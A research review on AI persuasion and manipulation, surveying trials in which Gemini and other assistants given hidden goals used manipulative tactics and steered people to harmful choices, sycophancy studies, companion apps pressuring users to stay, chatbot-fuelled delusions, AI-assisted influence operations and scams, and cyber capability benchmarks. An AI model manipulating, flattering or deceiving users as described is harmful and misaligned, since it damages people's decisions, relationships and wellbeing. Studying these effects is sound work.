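Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. In a separate test where a second model played the participant, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with 1.9% when Gemini's task was to help the simulated person decide. A model with a goal to promote can therefore use manipulative tactics even when nobody asks for them.

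The exact rates are uncertain because another language model did the counting. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a set of harder ones. Experts reviewed a small number of the hard cases. They agreed with the model slightly more often than chance, and with ordinary human raters no more often than chance. Some of this disagreement comes from the concept of manipulation itself. A warning about a policy's dangers is a fair argument if the dangers are real and an appeal to fear if the speaker exaggerates them, and people disagree about what counts as exaggeration.

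When Gemini was instructed to manipulate people, more than three times as many of its replies contained manipulative tactics, but it was hardly more successful. On public policy, no outcome differed significantly between the two versions of Gemini. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing preferences, but it did not get significantly more people to switch preferences or stake their bonus. Health was an exception, where 55% of people switched supplements after talking to the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the other version, but the researchers did not count tactics in that experiment.

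Some tactics may backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it demonised a group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are weak evidence of which tactics work, because the researchers did not assign individual tactics at random or correct for the number of correlations they tested. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

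This matters for safety testing because propensity is much easier to measure. A developer can scan thousands of a model's replies before release without recruiting anyone. But the DeepMind results suggest that such a scan can't replace experiments on people, because how often a model uses these tactics doesn't reliably predict whether they succeed.

### Choices with a harmful answer

An earlier and much smaller trial came closer to measuring whether people end up worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants worked through imaginary situations with four options each. The researchers had classed one option as best and three as harmful. In the financial situations, the harmful options included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. In the emotional situations,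 such as a conflict with someone, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again. One group talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help them. The second group's assistant had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same kind of aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

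In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the simple manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, the rates were about 61% and about 30%. (The paper's abstract and results section give slightly different figures for these, and the neutral rate is either 28.3% or 35.8%.) Manipulation also made people less likely to choose the best option. In the financial situations, 31.7% of decisions moved to the best option after a conversation with the neutral assistant, compared with 5.3% with the simple manipulative one.

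These gaps are larger than most in the DeepMind study, partly because Sabour and colleagues compared a harmful assistant with a helpful one, so each gap combines the damage done by the first with the good done by the second. No group made the decisions without an assistant, so the trial can't separate the two effects. It also had only about 40 people per assistant in each kind of situation, and none of them risked losing anything by their decisions.

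Giving the assistant a list of psychological strategies made no detectable difference to how often people switched to harmful options, but it may have made its hidden motive easier to spot. In the financial situations, 28.9% of people who used this assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the simple manipulative assistant and none for the neutral one. Even so, 78.9% called the assistant with the strategies helpful.

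Both trials suggest that a hidden goal accounts for most of the manipulative effect. A company that wanted its shopping assistant to favour expensive products would only have to tell it which products to recommend, and would not need an expert in manipulation to write the instructions.

They also show how much a propensity score depends on which tactics are counted. In the emotional situations, the assistant with the strategies relied mostly on making the participant feel good, which Sabour and colleagues call "pleasure induction". This tactic appeared in 45.8% of its replies, while guilt-tripping appeared in only 5.1%. DeepMind's eight tactics are mostly threats and pressure, and don't include charm or flattery.

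### Flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, can influence people through their wish for approval, and it occurs in ordinary products. It does not fit the usual picture of manipulation well, because the model has no hidden goal and nobody has told it to deceive.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across a large set of requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer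 in 51% of cases on average. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates may not apply to current models.

The team then tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which forum users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves more "in the right" than those who read the criticism, by about 2.0 points on a 7-point scale in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points.

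In the third, more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. People who talked to it felt 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the critical one (interval 0.81 to 1.26), and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends (0.22 to 0.75). These effects are at most about half as large as those in the first experiment with imagined conflicts. People know far more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, so a chatbot's opinion may count for less.

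Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattery. These messages are better evidence than a rating, although writing a message for researchers is easier than sending it.

In one experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted the source less than those who were told a person had, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. A colder, more machine-like style made no difference either.

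Participants preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality in the live experiment and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so Cheng and colleagues argue that the usual methods of improving a chatbot can make it more sycophantic, even if the company intends no harm.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. One chatbot endorsed the user and the other disapproved, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some of the participants who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The results show that flattery makes people surer of themselves and less conciliatory,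 and the imagined conflicts suggest that this happens even when most outsiders would say the person was wrong.

### What ethics rules keep out of the laboratory

Most limits of these trials follow from the duty not to hurt participants. Sabour's team used hypothetical decisions and excluded people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, who may be the people a manipulative model would harm most. The DeepMind researchers let participants risk a few pounds at most. King (2026), who announced the DeepMind study for the company, described its method as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world", but participants could not look up the invented products or talk to a friend before they decided.

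Low stakes could make a model look more dangerous than it is, because people may follow bad advice more readily when only a small bonus depends on it. The experiments could also understate the danger, because a real fraudster can exploit someone's debts, illness or loneliness, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment to do that.

Debriefing also makes it hard to study whether the effects last. At the end of the DeepMind study, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on what they had learned. The researchers had lied to them about money and health products, so this debriefing was necessary. A survey six months later would measure the effects of both the debriefing and the model.

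In the trials by DeepMind and Sabour's team, researchers also gave the models their hidden goals, so the results show what can happen when a company or criminal tells a model to manipulate users. They don't show how often anyone gives such instructions, or how often a model would pursue a hidden goal of its own. The sycophancy experiments are closer to ordinary use, since commercial models flatter people without special instructions.

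As in most persuasion trials, all the conversations took place in a single session. Over months, a model could build trust before giving harmful advice, but users could also notice the manipulation, as more than a quarter did in the financial situations when the assistant had the psychological strategies. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing, and long relationships with chatbots are most likely in those settings.

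### Thresholds and rules

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious dangers. Several have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Persuasion is not among the framework's five "research categories" for less developed concerns either. The framework touches on it only by mentioning social engineering (tricking people into giving access to a system) as something a highly autonomous model might do.

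OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set new criteria for which risks the company tracks. A tracked risk must have a plausible path to "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be measurable, be new compared with what existing tools allow, and cause harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

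Persuasion meets some of these criteria better than others. The trials show that researchers can measure it, but propaganda and fraud existed long before language models, and it is hard to trace how a shift in opinion would lead to thousands of deaths. These are reasons for a framework designed for catastrophes to put biological weapons first.

The argument against the change is that the bar excludes the kind of harm persuasion is most likely to cause. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society. A model that led ten million people to lose $100 each would cost them a billion dollars in total, which is far below OpenAI's bar. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

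Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. This definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. Gemini's 65% in the finance experiments might qualify if the money were real and the advice bad, but nobody has tested that.

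The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. That judgement can take competitors' releases into account. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available, the framework treats the added risk from another release as probably low. This is reasonable for any single release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others. The new version also introduced lower warning levels for some risks, though not for manipulation.

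The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its safety tests, included results on manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues later reported how often Gemini used manipulative tactics and gave detailed results by domain and country. Outsiders who had only the original card could not have seen that how often Gemini used these tactics was only loosely related to how well it succeeded.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers under the Act, also covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

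An outcome test avoids banning ordinary advertising or a passionate speech, but it is hard to apply before a model's release. Researchers can't cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to infer it from small bets and made-up supplements. A rule against manipulative tactics would be easier to check in advance, and Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tactics wrong people even when they fail. But the rule would miss an assistant that politely gives bad advice in someone else's interest. In Sabour's trial, such an assistant did as much damage as one equipped with psychological tactics.

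## Persuasion outside the laboratory: propaganda, elections, companions and scams

Most people in the trials had agreed to hear one side of an argument, usually in a single conversation, and had little to lose by changing their minds. Outside the laboratory, propagandists have to find an audience, fraudsters want people's savings, and some users talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Observing real use can show how often propaganda, fraud and prolonged chatbot use occur and how they turn out, which no ethical experiment could do.

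Cause is much harder to establish this way. People choose which posts to read and which chatbots to use, and those who choose differently tend to differ in other ways. If lonely people talk to chatbots more than others do, a survey will show that heavy users are lonelier, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

To measure persuasion in a real setting, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for several months on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as humans, in one case as a rape survivor, and the forum's users had not agreed to take part. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were several times as likely as human ones to earn the mark that users award for changing their view. They dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment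 in April 2025.

The result is weak evidence. No finished paper exists for other experts to check, and the humans in the comparison were whoever chose to comment, not a randomly assigned group. The forum also attracts people who want to hear the other side. Some of the success may have come from the invented life stories, which an honest human could not have used.

### Influence operations

In an influence operation, people hide who they are while trying to sway opinion or politics. AI companies can see some of this work because the operators type requests into the companies' products. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it has banned. Michigan Public (2024) reported that OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo thought AI helped operators write more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

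A Russian operation from 2026 had the same problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies, and told it to hide any sign that the author was Russian. The institute's website relied more on plagiarism than on AI. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including one on migration under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

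Typical posts had few views. The operation's channels on the messaging service Telegram did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though the count doesn't show how many were real or read the posts.

In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), OpenAI reported two operations that had reached further, a Russian one it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". The ratings below come from OpenAI's August report and Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. They use the Brookings Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

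| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Writing posts and replies | Few views per post, some larger Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark | Writing reports to superiors | A hoax that drew a response from a European politician | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Pitching and polishing articles | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
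| Bogus Bylines, comments | Writing batches of comments | Little engagement | 2 |

Dark Clark is the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes its best-known hoax. The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events, and the story then reached the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

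The hoax shows that a small operation can set off a public argument on another continent. It is weak evidence about AI, because the deception depended on impersonating officials and on an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for tasks other than generating fake material. They also ran a fake think tank. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the think tank's staff in Latin America seem to have written most of its original content, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

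A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. The scale measures spread, and a politician who already dislikes Bandera's admirers can spread a story about them without being persuaded by it.

The Iranian operation offers a more useful comparison because the same operators used the same company's models in two ways. Their comments on social media went almost unnoticed, but the articles they submitted to small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented journalists reached those outlets' existing readers. OpenAI found that, across the campaigns it investigated, false stories placed in established media likewise appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. It had already concluded in its February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), that the popularity of the accounts posting AI-generated content probably mattered more than the content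 itself.

Operators have responded by looking for people who already have an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They needed to persuade only the influencer, whose followers would then spread the message. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

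#### A propaganda site before and after AI

Threat reports rarely show what the same operators could do without AI. *Generative propaganda* by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) comes closer because it examines nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, published before and after the site adopted AI tools. The site doubled its output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, adds that its articles did not become less credible or less persuasive.

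This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but a before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as a budget increase at about the same time. Publishing twice as many articles also doesn't mean getting twice as many readers. Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, had plenty of material but almost no audience in 2023, when an analyst told CyberScoop that posts sharing its articles drew "a handful or so of views" at most.

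#### Who reports the evidence

OpenAI's reports are the most detailed public source on these operations, but the company investigates misuse of its own product and decides which cases to publish. It also sees only part of each operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. They can also run an open model on their own computers, where no company can watch them.

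The operators' own claims of success are even less reliable, since people paid to influence foreigners have a reason to tell their superiors that it is working. Some of the Russians took credit for events they had not caused, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that internal documents seemed to inflate results through misleading calculations.

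### The American midterm elections of 2026

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections with heavy spending on AI-generated advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertisements, found close to 300 AI-generated advertisements and more than $187 million spent promoting them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. In 2024, such spending was about $50,000. The group finds these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, and calls its list an undercount in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

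KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans. Two Democrats targeted by the advertisements won. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, who was running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

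Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the advertisements failed partly because so many were absurd. A Texan programmer told KPBS he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall what any of them were about. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects voters to be unable to tell AI advertisements from others by 2028. He may be right, but conventional advertisements also look real and typically move opinion very little.

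The results don't tell us whether the advertisements had any effect. Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and we don't know how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. A candidate who lost by eight points might have lost by nine without them, or by seven if voters resented being lied to. Comparing campaigns that used AI with those that didn't wouldn't settle the matter either, because a campaign that is already losing may be more willing to risk a shocking video. The defeats do rule out an effect large enough to overcome a strong national swing.

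Foreign operations also seem to have achieved little. CNA reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others but judged them minimal overall. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from one another. In early October, the Doppelgänger operation targeted the United States, Israel and the upcoming French elections at once, using more than 50 fake accounts, over 1,000 automated ones and more than 150,000 posts on X.

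Some operations may not have been discovered. Others may have had different aims, since most of the Iranian articles concerned relations with the United States rather than the midterms. Election results also can't show whether people are slowly losing trust in institutions, which Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA is the greater danger. He said this loss of trust happens because the existence of convincing fakes lets people dismiss real evidence.

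### Reach, and why it may stop being a limit

Nimmo's point about distribution applies to honest campaigns too. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used simulations based on real-world conditions to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. Including the cost of getting voters to take part, they estimated $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A campaign with $10 million would persuade about 135,000 to 208,000 people with a chatbot, against 100,000 without one. That could decide a close race, but it is at best about twice what campaigns can already achieve. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

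Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have argued more broadly that fears about AI and elections are overstated. Misleading content was cheap and plentiful before language models existed, and most people pay it little attention, so on this view more or better content changes little. The foreign operations of 2026 fit the argument well. So does the money behind the AI advertisements, since airtime is still expensive even when AI makes the video cheap to produce.

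An invented example shows how much reach matters. Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale. It reaches 5% of voters, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. The average shift across the electorate is

10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

Ten points is a large effect for political persuasion. In the British trials of 2025, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. The average shift across all voters is still tiny because 95% of them never talk to the chatbot.

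Now suppose half the electorate uses an assistant that slants its answers in the same direction. With the other numbers unchanged, the shift is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 points. If the scale measures the chance of voting for one of two candidates, that candidate gains 2 points and the opponent loses 2, so the gap between them changes by 4 points. Repeated conversations might also stop the effect from fading, which would raise the shift to 5 points.

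These figures are not forecasts. An assistant that hid its slant would probably have to argue less forcefully than the chatbots in the trials, which openly made a case. If each user moved by only 2 points and the effect did not fade, the average shift would be 1 point. The effects of rival assistants with opposite slants could also cancel out. But the example shows that the argument about reach weakens if people come to chatbots on their own, and Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use them.

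#### How many people ask chatbots about elections

About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and another quarter use them regularly but less often, according to a Pew Research Center survey (2026). Few of them seem to use chatbots to follow elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults had used one for information about the midterms. If that entire 8% had used a slanted assistant, the calculation above would give a shift of about 0.3 points.

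Other surveys suggest a larger audience. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to look up a race with AI. People often don't follow through on such plans, and these surveys covered voters while Pew covered all adults. About twice as many people in The Standard's survey had already received election information through an AI summary in a search engine, without having to choose to consult a chatbot.

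*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on two collections of real chatbot conversations, one from Grok and one donated by ChatGPT users. Political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries. Users asked factual questions, such as when the election was, far more often than they asked whom to vote for.

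This is only partly reassuring. Most of the persuasion in the trials came from facts, so someone who asks about a candidate's record is asking for the most persuasive material. An assistant could favour one side by choosing which true facts to include, and checking its answers for errors would not reveal this.

Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots' answers about who can vote, and when, where and how to do it, were mostly right about 92% to 95% of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting without persuading them of anything, for example by giving a deadline that has already passed.

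Campaigns have started trying to influence chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a tool that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite most. Its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now". An assistant's answers could therefore become slanted even if the company that runs it doesn't want that. No one yet knows how well these efforts work or whether rival campaigns cancel each other out.

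### Long relationships with chatbots

Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. In Pew's survey, one in ten American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, equivalent to more than 20 million people. Fewer used them for companionship. People who use chatbots in these ways give them regular attention and are willing to confide in them, both of which propagandists struggle to get.

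Companies that earn money from this attention have a reason to prolong it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Many replies discouraged the user from leaving, for instance by expressing hurt, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the farewell. In the researchers' experiments, people who received these manipulative replies stayed in the conversation longer than people who received neutral ones, partly because the replies made them curious or angry.

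This is stronger evidence than either observation or an experiment would be alone. The real conversations show that commercial apps use the tactics, and the random assignment shows that the tactics prolong conversations. But the effect was a few more messages, not a changed belief or serious harm. Someone who stays to argue with an app that pressures them not to leave may still delete it the next day.

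Anthropic studied a wider range of use in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of more than a million conversations with Claude. The study used automated classifiers to look for conversations that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. An example would be someone who sends a partner a message that Claude wrote and later regrets it. Severe cases made up a small share of all conversations. Users tended to rate the flagged conversations more highly than others, which fits the finding that people prefer a flattering chatbot.

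A rare event can still affect many people. In a hypothetical case where people held 100 million conversations a day and one in 5,000 went badly wrong, there would be 20,000 bad conversations a day. But the Anthropic researchers assessed the potential for harm using only the text of conversations. They usually could not see what a person did afterwards, or whether the person would have done the same after talking to a friend.

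#### Delusions and self-harm

The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. The New York Times reported in 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent about three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that the discovery was real. He began to doubt it after Google's Gemini told him it was very unlikely to be true.

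Two families sued chatbot companies after their teenage sons killed themselves. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

Transcripts can establish what a chatbot wrote. That matters even if the outcome would have been the same without the chatbot, because a company should not release a product that encourages a delusion or discourages a suicidal teenager from seeking help. In Brooks's case, it is also hard to deny that the chatbot had some influence, because his belief grew out of the conversation and weakened when another source contradicted it.

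We can't tell from these cases how often chatbots cause such harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and one in 5,000 would have a first episode of psychosis in a given year anyway. Many of those 20,000 people would discuss their delusions with the chatbot, so journalists could find hundreds of alarming transcripts even if it had caused none of the episodes. The published cases could also understate the harm, because most people who become deluded or distressed never publish their conversations, and a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't cause.

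In a 2025 experiment, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the experiment could not show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

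The cases show that a chatbot can help sustain an extreme belief for weeks in some people, which the short trials could not have found. They fall far short of Amodei's prediction that models could brainwash most people into any ideology. Nobody appears to have chosen the beliefs in advance, and they grew out of the user's own hopes and fears. A system that agrees with everyone would be a poor tool for making a whole population agree with a government.

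### Scams

A fraudster needs to achieve much less than a propagandist. A false belief only has to last until the victim sends the money, so it doesn't matter that the effects of persuasion fade. The fraudster also doesn't need to persuade the average person, because a handful of victims among thousands of targets can pay for the whole operation.

OpenAI's February 2026 update describes romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to love the victim to get money. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also lists fake legal services among the uses of ChatGPT, and notes that the schemes follow long-standing tactics. In a case OpenAI calls "Date Bait", targeted social media advertisements seem to have been a key reason people engaged with the scam.

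AI can make fraud much worse without being more persuasive than a human, because it removes the limit set by labour. As an invented example, suppose ten fraudsters can each keep up 20 romantic conversations at once, and one target in 50 eventually pays $5,000. They have 200 targets, four victims and $20,000. With a model writing the messages, each fraudster might supervise 200 conversations. Even if the model were only half as convincing, so that one target in 100 paid, the group would have 20 victims and $100,000.

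The same is true of spear phishing, in which a scammer sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person to get them to click a link or reveal a password. Writing a good one used to require research on each target. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested a system in which a model searched the internet for information about each participant and then wrote the email. Participants clicked the links in these emails about as often as those in emails by human experts, and several times as often as those in a generic control message.

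This randomised test measured a real action, but in a small group of volunteers, and a click is only the first step of a fraud. Spam filters, a browser warning or a second login check may still stop the attack. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may write better messages. The larger change is probably the cost, because a criminal who can match an expert for almost nothing can send tailored emails to people who were never worth an expert's time.

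Official fraud figures can't yet show how much of this has happened. Agencies such as the FBI add up the losses victims report, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Many never report a loss, out of shame or because they expect no help. Total losses can also rise because criminals recruit more workers, buy more advertisements or move into cryptocurrency. To isolate the effect of AI, investigators would need to compare similar fraud groups with and without it, much as Wack and colleagues compared one propaganda site before and after it started using AI.

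## Tests of hacking skill: benchmarks, simulated networks and developers' thresholds

Hacking tests are easier to repeat for each new model than persuasion experiments because they don't need human participants, only a computer for the model to attack and a program that checks whether the attack worked. Most of the public evidence on AI and hacking comes from such tests, although their targets are usually easier to break into than a well-run company's network.

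### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which human hackers also solve in competitions. The solver must exploit a weakness in a small system to reach a hidden string of text, the flag. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford published in 2024, consists of 40 such puzzles from four human competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours to solve each one. Without hints, the best models of the time solved no puzzle that had taken those teams longer than 11 minutes.

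The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has its own puzzles in four grades. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest, the expert puzzles, suit a specialist with at least ten years' experience. No model solved any of the expert puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

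Other tests use real flaws that maintainers have already fixed. CyberGym, from researchers at Berkeley, uses 1,507 flaws in open-source programs, and CVE-Bench uses 40 serious ones in web applications. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, some based on flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and in V8, which runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The table compares these tests with The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built.

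| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What success leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A small system with a weakness that someone can exploit | Finding the hidden flag | Attacking a target that may have no solution |
| CyberGym | The unrepaired code and a description of the flaw | An input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one | Turning the crash into control |
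| CVE-Bench | A running web application, with or without a description of its flaw | One of eight kinds of damage, such as logging in as administrator | Moving on to other machines |
| ExploitGym | A description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Running the model's own code on the target | Finding the flaw |
| The Last Ones | A foothold inside a network | Steps completed towards stealing protected data | Getting in, and escaping notice |

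Scores on different tests are not comparable, even when the tasks look alike. In ExploitGym, a model that gets most of the way to an exploit gets no credit. ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in V8, gives credit for 16 intermediate results and pools them across five attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both.

### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which attacks can be tested safely. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, including mapping the machines, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

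In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times in 10.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish, but give only a rough estimate of how often it would. The intervals below are calculated from the number of completions.

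| Model | Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

A model that finishes three times in ten attempts could plausibly have a true completion rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, it would finish three or more times in about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. At 65%, it would finish three or fewer times about as rarely.

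The improvement from 3 to 6 completions could therefore be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their completion counts would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. Better evidence that the newer version improved comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The April version never finished it because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

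More attempts would narrow the intervals for this network, but they would not show how the model would do on one with different software and different set-up mistakes. AISI had only two ranges at the time.

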